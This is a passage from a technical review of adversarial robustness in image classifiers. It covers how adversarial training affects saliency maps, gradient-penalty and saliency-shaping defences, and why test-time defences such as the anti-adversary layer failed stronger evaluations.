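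### How adversarial training changes a teacher's maps

The edges in a photograph are the same for every teacher, so edge detection alone can't explain why the guided maps from adversarially trained teachers were much better. The teacher's convolutional layers also determine which parts of the image remain in the map, and adversarial training changes those layers. It also changes the true gradient, which often comes to resemble the object. For example, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that the gradients of adversarially trained face classifiers trace the eyes, nose, mouth and contours of the face.

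Etmann and colleagues measure this resemblance with the *alignment* between an image and its saliency map $g = \nabla_x z_y(x)$, where $y$ is the predicted class:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x^\top g|}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

Alignment is the length of the image's projection onto the direction of the gradient. It is zero if the image and gradient are at right angles and largest if they lie along the same line. For a two-class classifier with a linear score and no constant term, the alignment equals the image's distance to the decision boundary, so a more robust classifier of this kind must have a better-aligned saliency map.

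For a deep ReLU network, they proved only an upper bound on $\rho(x)$, the distance to the nearest boundary under the linear approximation:

$$\rho(x) \le \alpha(x) + \lVert x\rVert\,\left\lVert \frac{g^\dagger}{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert} - \frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right\rVert + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}$$

Here $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the true class's lead over the nearest rival, and $\beta^\dagger$ is the part of that lead that comes from the network's bias terms. The middle term measures how far the logit's gradient points away from $g^\dagger$, which is also the error in negative saliency from ignoring the rival. A robust network must have high alignment if both extra terms are small, but the bound barely constrains alignment if they are large.

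Etmann and colleagues tested the relationship between alignment and robustness by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with increasingly strong penalties on the loss gradient. Median alignment rose with median robustness, but within any one ImageNet model they saw no correlation between an image's alignment and its distance to the decision boundary. On MNIST the two were closely correlated for individual images, but median alignment stopped rising once the models became robust enough. The experiments used the penalty instead of adversarial training, so the results support a general link between alignment and robustness but don't show the specific effect of adversarial training.

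The measure's main drawback for an attack is that its formula takes an absolute value, so an image and its negative have the same alignment with the map. In the ImageNet model, the median of $x^\top g$ without the absolute value was about zero, so the gradient pointed away from the image for roughly half of the images. A guided map that simply recovered the image would therefore have the wrong overall direction about half the time, however high the alignment. Better alignment may be part of the reason adversarially trained teachers are useful, but it can't be the only one.

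Another possible reason is that their gradients are harder to distort. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) argues that adversarial training guards against the arbitrary gradients that Srinivas and Fleuret described, because it computes the loss on images perturbed along the gradient. This protects the loss gradient but not necessarily the logit map, since adding the same function to every logit leaves the loss unchanged, even on perturbed images.

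### Why the maps become sparse

Adversarial training also concentrates the gradient on fewer pixels, probably because of the per-pixel limit on the perturbation. To first order, the worst perturbation within a limit of $\epsilon$ per pixel raises the loss by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the loss gradient's absolute entries, so training against it penalises that sum. The gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$ have about the same Euclidean length, but their sums are 1 and 1.42, so the penalty is smaller for the gradient that uses a single pixel. If the limit were on the perturbation's Euclidean length, training would penalise the gradient's Euclidean length, which is about the same for both.

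Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, turned this intuition into a theorem for two-class networks with one hidden layer. As the amount of data and the number of hidden units grow, while the perturbation limit and the weight decay shrink at matched rates, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible average loss. Among all such classifiers, this one minimises a combination of the average absolute gradient sum and a measure of the function's complexity.

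The theorem covers a variant of adversarial training that matches the usual method only for certain losses. In experiments beyond the theorem's scope, with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, training with larger perturbations gave smaller gradient sums and sparser gradients. As the explanation predicts, training with a limit on the perturbations' Euclidean norm did not make the gradients sparser.

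Sparsity makes a map easier to read, but there is no clear reason why it would make the map a better training perturbation. If SAT uses only the map's signs, an entry close to zero changes its pixel as much as the largest entry does, and the sparsity disappears. If SAT uses the map's values, most pixels hardly change. A concentrated gradient also gives an attacker less advantage over random noise, as the earlier calculation with 300 input values showed.

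### Stability and human judgement

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training improves saliency maps in some respects and worsens them in another. On CIFAR-10, it raised the plain gradient map's Gini index, a measure of sparsity, from 0.49 to 0.68. Adding random noise to the image also changed the maps less. But the maps became less stable relative to the network's output, so they could change noticeably even when the logits barely moved and the predicted class stayed the same. The score for this instability rose from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST.

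Stability under changes to the image probably matters more for SAT. The method computes a map at the original image and follows it for a step of 8/255, so a map that changes slowly stays accurate for more of that step. Stability under random noise is only indirect evidence that a map changes slowly along the step, since a step against the gradient may cross more sharply curved parts of the network than noise does.

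To reduce the instability, Bhusal and colleagues added a block that blurs the features in an early layer during adversarial training. They asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate saliency maps on a five-point scale. Ratings of whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision averaged 2.08 for normal training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 for adversarial training with blurring. In a side-by-side choice, 58% preferred the maps from the network with blurring, 27% those from the adversarially trained network without it and 15% those from the normal one. Participants often described the maps from the adversarially trained network without blurring as sharper but incomplete.

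### Do better-looking maps make more robust students?

Mangla and colleagues base their claim about quality on the belief that adversarially trained networks produce better maps, which they support with example images. They also consider detailed maps better than boxes, and SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Grad-CAM++ stronger than guided backpropagation. Some of the results support these views. Detailed maps from adversarially trained teachers were better than those from normally trained ones, and SmoothGrad beat guided backpropagation with both kinds of teacher.

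Other results contradict this ordering. On CIFAR-10, crude boxes from normal teachers worked far better than detailed maps from the same teachers. With an adversarially trained teacher, Guided Grad-CAM++ was no better than guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation gave the worst students of all with normal teachers, although it became popular because its pictures look much cleaner than plain gradients.

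The ordering almost disappears when SAT is combined with PGD training. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, PGD-SAT's accuracy ranged only from 61.29% to 62.68% across the full-weight teachers and maps, with boxes giving the highest. Guided maps from the normal ResNet-34 gave 1.0% accuracy with SAT alone but 62.48% with PGD-SAT. TRADES-SAT also had its best CIFAR-100 results with boxes at every perturbation size. The attacks on the current network evidently supply most of the robustness, so the choice of map matters much less.

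A more relevant measure of quality would be how much a step against the teacher's map lowers another network's margin. Mangla and colleagues do not report this for each explanation method. This measurement would show whether SmoothGrad's maps help because they transfer better to the student, and it would have revealed a misleading guided map before training.

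## How else can the same gradients be used to defend a model?

Besides turning input gradients into stored training images, a defender can penalise large gradients during training or train the model so that its saliency map takes a chosen form. A defender can also reverse the attack when the classifier is in use, by moving each image towards the class the network already predicts. Gradient penalties have held up best under strong attacks, coming within five points of adversarial training on ImageNet. Reversing the attack did not improve robustness in better tests, despite impressive early results.

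### Penalising large gradients

We can put FGSM's first-order effect on the loss in place of the inner attack in adversarial training:

$$\max_{|\delta_k|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,y) \;\approx\; L(x,y) + \epsilon\sum_k|\partial_k L(x,y)|$$

Training can minimise the right-hand side directly, using only the gradient at the clean image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, to first order, FGSM training with equal weight on clean and perturbed images is equivalent to adding a penalty half this large.

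Gradient penalties are older than the term "adversarial examples". Drucker and Le Cun introduced them in 1992 as *double backpropagation*. One backward pass computes the gradient with respect to the image, and a second finds how to change the weights to shrink it. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested the idea as a defence. They minimised

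$$L(x,y) + \lambda\sum_k\big(\partial_k L(x,y)\big)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

A network could satisfy a penalty on its saliency map without becoming more robust. In the earlier two-class example, the true class's logit has gradient $(2, 1)$ and its rival's has $(3, -1)$. Subtracting $2a + b$ from both logits, where $a$ and $b$ are the input values, changes the gradients to $(0, 0)$ and $(1, -2)$. The penalty is now zero and the negative-saliency step does nothing, but FGSM still changes the label at $\epsilon = 0.1$.

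Penalising the loss gradient leaves a different loophole. That gradient contains the factor $1-p_y$, so a network can reduce the penalty by becoming more confident without becoming more robust. Suppose a linear two-class classifier has a margin of 4, and the absolute entries of the margin's gradient add up to 10. The decision boundary is then at $\epsilon = 0.4$, and the absolute entries of the loss gradient add up to 0.18. Doubling both logits leaves the boundary where it was but reduces the loss gradient's sum to 0.0067.

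In practice, too, gradients can be small where a network is not robust. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured the loss gradients of an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The absolute values of the gradient's entries summed to 3,021 on average for images on which ten-step PGD could fool the network, and to 0.030 for the few on which it could not. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to zero, so it fooled the network on those few images too.

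### From transferred attacks to AutoAttack

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small networks on MNIST and two other datasets of small images. Against FGSM perturbations transferred from other networks, the penalised networks were generally the most accurate at large $\epsilon$. Networks trained on FGSM examples were sometimes slightly more accurate up to $\epsilon = 0.3$, the perturbation size used in their training. But the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to perturbations computed on themselves, which also fooled all the other networks equally well. The penalty therefore protected mainly against attackers who could not see the model.

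Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found another weakness, a striking difference in gradient size between training and test images. This suggests that a network can have small gradients on its training images and larger ones on others.

Later results were closer to those of adversarial training. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) applied gradient penalties to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and used gradient-free attacks to check that the penalty was not merely hiding the gradient. Against perturbations of 2/255 and 8/255, adversarial training was about five percentage points more robust than the best penalised networks, but took more than twice as long.

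The strongest result for a penalty comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, who penalised the sum of the gradient's absolute entries in a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier. They started from an ordinarily trained network and never showed it a perturbed image. They also trained versions of ResNet-50 with different *activation functions*, the non-linear functions applied at each unit. GELU is a smooth alternative to ReLU. The table gives their ImageNet results, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

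| Network | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 |
| Swin | Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 51.58 |
| Swin | Three-step PGD | 77.20 | 56.12 |
| ResNet-50, ReLU | Gradient penalty | 16.94 | 6.82 |
| ResNet-50, ReLU | Three-step PGD | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| ResNet-50, GELU | Gradient penalty | 60.34 | 30.00 |
| ResNet-50, GELU | Three-step PGD | 59.34 | 32.64 |

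On the Swin network, the penalty took 63% as long per batch as PGD training. The two methods differed in robust accuracy by only 0.4 points at 1/255 and 1.2 points at 2/255, although the PGD network was trained for 4/255. AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack, so small gradients alone are unlikely to explain the result.

The choice of activation function mattered much more for the penalty than for PGD training. A ReLU network's gradients jump between linear regions, so the penalty is not differentiable, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue that gradient descent is therefore not guaranteed to reduce it. The jumps also mean that the gradient can be small at an image but large just outside its linear region. With smooth activations, the gradient changes gradually. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also needed an optimiser that adapts its step sizes and a low initial learning rate,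 without which accuracy collapsed even on smooth networks.

### Shaping the saliency map

If a robust network is robust partly because its saliency map resembles the object, a defender could train for that resemblance directly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested this with image edges. The strength of the saliency map correlated with the strength of the edges at −0.45 in an ordinary Swin network and at +0.56 in both the PGD-trained and the penalised network.

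They then trained a network to align the signed gradient of a likely class's logit with a map of the edges, without penalising the gradient's size. Its clean accuracy was 76.80%. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, its accuracy was 35.02%, compared with zero for ordinary training. This is good evidence that shaping a map can improve robustness, although the gradient may also have shrunk as a side effect. Aligning the loss gradient or the unsigned heat map with the edges did not work well.

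Other attempts to shape the gradient have failed under strong attacks. JARN, for example, trains a network so that its loss gradient resembles the input image. In *Get Fooled for the Right Reason*, Sarkar, Gali and colleagues (2021) list one version with CIFAR-10 accuracy of 67.20% under FGSM, 15.50% under 20-step PGD and 0.26% under AutoAttack.

Their own method uses an adversarially trained teacher, as SAT often does, and Balasubramanian is an author of both papers. But this method trains the student to reproduce the teacher's maps instead of stepping against them. Its first stage minimises

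$$L(x,y) + \gamma\,\big\lVert\nabla_x z_y^{S}(x) - \nabla_x z_y^{T}(x)\big\rVert^2 + \beta D$$

where $S$ is the student and $T$ the teacher. The term $D$ comes from a *discriminator*, a third network that learns to tell the two sets of maps apart while the student learns to make them indistinguishable. The second stage keeps these terms and also matches the student's loss gradient to the strongest part of the teacher's map. It starts with the top 90% of pixels and narrows the selection in steps, down to 50% for CIFAR-10. The aim is to leave an attacker only the most important pixels of the object to work with.

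| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | 20-step PGD, 8/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD | 87.25 | 45.90 | 44.04 |
| Teacher-guided map matching | 90.63 | 59.59 | 54.71 |

The student outperforms ordinary PGD training by more than ten points under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy under 20-step PGD is 28.32%, compared with 23.5% for PGD training.

The method depends heavily on the teacher. When Sarkar and colleagues used a teacher that had adversarial training on Tiny ImageNet and then ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the student's accuracy under 20-step PGD was only 46.60%. They give the training computation as 10% to 20% of that for adversarial training in one place and as 10% to 20% extra in another. The second figure is more realistic for someone who has to train the teacher first.

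Matching the maps may not explain the gain. A student could reproduce the teacher's logit map by shifting all its logits equally, without becoming any more robust. The printed formula for the second stage also has a sign problem. It rewards the student for making its loss gradient equal to the teacher's map, but the two normally point in roughly opposite directions, since the map shows which changes raise the true class's logit and the gradient shows which changes raise the loss. The code may include a minus sign that the formula lacks. Sarkar and colleagues also report no adaptive attack against their method.

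### Adding explanations to adversarial training

A more recent method keeps the attack and adds constraints on the explanation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combine four terms:

$$L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{egl}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{reg}}$$

The first of the four loss terms is the usual classification loss. The adversarial term penalises differences between the model's predicted probabilities for the clean image and its PGD version, and between their Grad-CAM heat maps. The explanation term compares the heat map with a guide to where the object is. The last term trains on blends of two images from the same class and encourages concise heat maps.

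The guide is a greyscale copy of the image. This avoids drawing masks, but it treats brightness as importance, so a bright sky counts for more than a dark animal in front of it.

Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each of eight datasets, four of ordinary photographs from the VLCS benchmark and four of wildlife-camera images from Terra Incognita. They attacked the models with ten-step PGD at $\epsilon = 0.02$, about five grey levels. On the LabelMe photographs, accuracy under attack rose from 4.24% with ordinary training to 55.66%, and at one camera location it rose from 3.61% to 42.40%.

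Nearly all of this gain came from adversarial training. Averaged over the eight datasets, robust accuracy was 13.1% with ordinary training and 56.5% with the full method, but 58.1% when Chen and colleagues removed the explanation term. Without the adversarial term, robust accuracy on the two datasets just mentioned was only 11.32% and 4.35%. Removing each term in turn doesn't show how much the requirement that heat maps stay stable under attack contributed, because that requirement is part of the adversarial term. The explanation term did improve one measure of explanation quality on some datasets, where removing the highlighted regions reduced the network's confidence more.

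In the published comparisons, a gradient penalty averaged 20.1%. ReLU may explain this poor result, because ResNet-50 normally uses it and the penalty also failed with it on ImageNet. The paper's additional attacks include FGSM, PGD with momentum and a method that makes more semantically coherent changes, but not AutoAttack. The evidence therefore supports the full method more as a way to improve explanations than as a way to improve on adversarial training.

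### Does saliency-guided training help?

Ismail and colleagues introduced *saliency-guided training* in 2021 to make saliency maps less noisy. At each training step, the method assigns random values to the pixels with the smallest gradients. It then penalises any difference between the network's outputs for the original and altered images, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ.

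Training the network to ignore the masked pixels is unlikely to stop a gradient attack, because those pixels contribute the least to FGSM's first-order effect and the training leaves the largest gradient entries unconstrained.

Two studies disagree about whether saliency-based training makes networks more robust. *Does Saliency-Based Training bring Robustness for Deep Neural Networks in Image Classification?* (Karkehabadi, 2023) found that it made them less robust on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Guesmi, Aswani and Shafique, 2024) found that it made them more robust on the same datasets.

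| | Karkehabadi | Guesmi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | two convolutional layers | AlexNet |
| CIFAR-10 network | ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet | ResNet-18 |
| Pixels masked, MNIST | 50% | 30% or 50% |
| Pixels masked, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 10% or 20% |
| Attacks | FGSM, PGD, iterated FGSM | FGSM, PGD, iterated FGSM with momentum |
| Reported effect | less robust | more robust |

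The attacks are nearly the same, so they are unlikely to explain the disagreement. Heavier masking might explain it on CIFAR-10, but Guesmi and colleagues also masked half the pixels on MNIST, and accuracy under FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.25$ still rose from 27.88% to 44.29%. Masking 30% of the pixels raised it to 51.79%. The studies also used different optimisers and learning rates, which could matter as much as the masking.

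The two methods may have masked different pixels. Karkehabadi sorted gradients by magnitude, while Guesmi and colleagues describe sorting the gradient values in ascending order. If the code keeps the signs, ascending order would put the most negative entries first, and those can be among the most important for an attacker.

The positive result also has a suspicious baseline. On MNIST under PGD at $\epsilon = 0.2$, Guesmi and colleagues report 16.36% accuracy for ordinary training, 49.08% for saliency-guided training and 55.69% for saliency-guided and adversarial training combined. Their network trained with FGSM alone reached only 8.33%, less than with ordinary training. Catastrophic overfitting could explain this low score, which makes the combination look better than it would beside a properly trained baseline. Neither study used AutoAttack, so the disagreement remains open.

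### Reversing the step at test time

A defence can also change the image just before classification instead of changing the network's weights. Saliency Adversarial Defense adds the saliency map to the image to strengthen the evidence for a class. The true class is unknown at test time, so such a defence has to rely on the predicted class.

Adding the logit map can weaken even a correct prediction. In the earlier two-class example, adding $c$ times the true class's map raises both logits by $5c$, so the margin stays the same. With the shifted logits, the same operation raises the true class's logit by $5c$ and the other's by $9c$, so the margin of 0.3 disappears at $c = 0.075$.

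The *anti-adversary layer* avoids this problem by using the loss. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, start with no change, $\gamma^0 = 0$, and repeat

$$\gamma^{t+1} = \gamma^t - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x+\gamma^t,\hat y)\big)$$

where $\hat y$ is the class that the network predicts for the original input. With a single step, this is FGSM with the sign reversed and the predicted class in place of the true one. They used two steps with $\alpha = 0.15$, so the defence could move a pixel almost ten times as far as an attacker limited to 8/255.

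If an attacker has already changed the prediction from cat to dog, the layer makes the model more confident that the image is a dog. Suppose the layer's step moves the margin of a linear two-class classifier 10 further from zero. A correctly classified image with a margin of 1 ends up at 11, and a misclassified one with a margin of −1 ends up at −11, still misclassified but with more confidence.

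The layer does, however, make the boundary harder for an attack to find. Without it, lowering the margin from 1 to 0.1 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.64, so an attacker can see that the perturbation is working. With it, the loss rises only from 0.000017 to 0.000041. An attack that follows the loss therefore gets almost no guidance until it has already succeeded, when the original margin becomes negative and the loss jumps to about 10.

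### What stronger tests found

Alfarra and colleagues reported that the layer raised a normally trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 4.8% to 72.7% under NES, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from output scores. For a network with adversarial training, they reported a rise from 60.53% to 79.21% under AutoAttack.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked the second network in two other ways. They computed PGD perturbations on the network without the layer and transferred them to the network with it. They also used RayS, which relies only on the predicted label, so the layer's effect on confidence doesn't matter.

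| Attack at 8/255 | Without the layer (%) | With the layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack run on each version | 60.53 | 79.21 |
| PGD perturbations from the network without the layer | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| RayS, 10,000 queries | 66.6 | 66.6 |

The whole improvement disappeared. Alfarra and colleagues had acknowledged that every image that fools the original network also fools the network with the layer, but they called an attacker who exploits this the least realistic case. With RayS, an attacker doesn't need to know about the layer. They also argued that the original network's robust accuracy is a lower bound on the defended network's, but if every image that fools the original also fools the defended network, it is an upper bound. The lower bound requires the layer never to change a correct prediction, but on CIFAR-100 one network's clean accuracy fell by almost a percentage point.

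Croce and colleagues examined nine test-time defences, including the anti-adversary layer. All nine had lower robust accuracy than originally reported. Four made an already robust network slightly weaker, and four others gave at most a small improvement. The remaining one raised robust accuracy from zero to 33.7%. With most of the defences, classification took between 2 and 518 times as long.

Another of the nine, by Wu and colleagues, also uses a reversed attack. It changes the image to raise the sum of the losses for all $k$ classes, whose gradient is

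$$\nabla_x\sum_{i} L(x,i) = k\Big(\sum_j p_j\nabla_x z_j - \frac{1}{k}\sum_j\nabla_x z_j\Big)$$

When one class has almost all the probability, this is $k$ times that class's centred saliency map, so the defence again strengthens the existing prediction. Wu and colleagues reported 65.70% robust accuracy, but Croce and colleagues reduced it to 61.0%, below the 63.0% for the same network without the defence.

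Some of the original overestimates arose because AutoAttack returns the clean image by default when it fails to fool a network. Transferring its outputs from a robust network to a defended version therefore tests the defence mostly on clean images. For one defence, this gave 60.9% accuracy. When Croce and colleagues also transferred the perturbed images from failed attacks, accuracy fell to 52.2%, below the 53.9% of the network without the defence.
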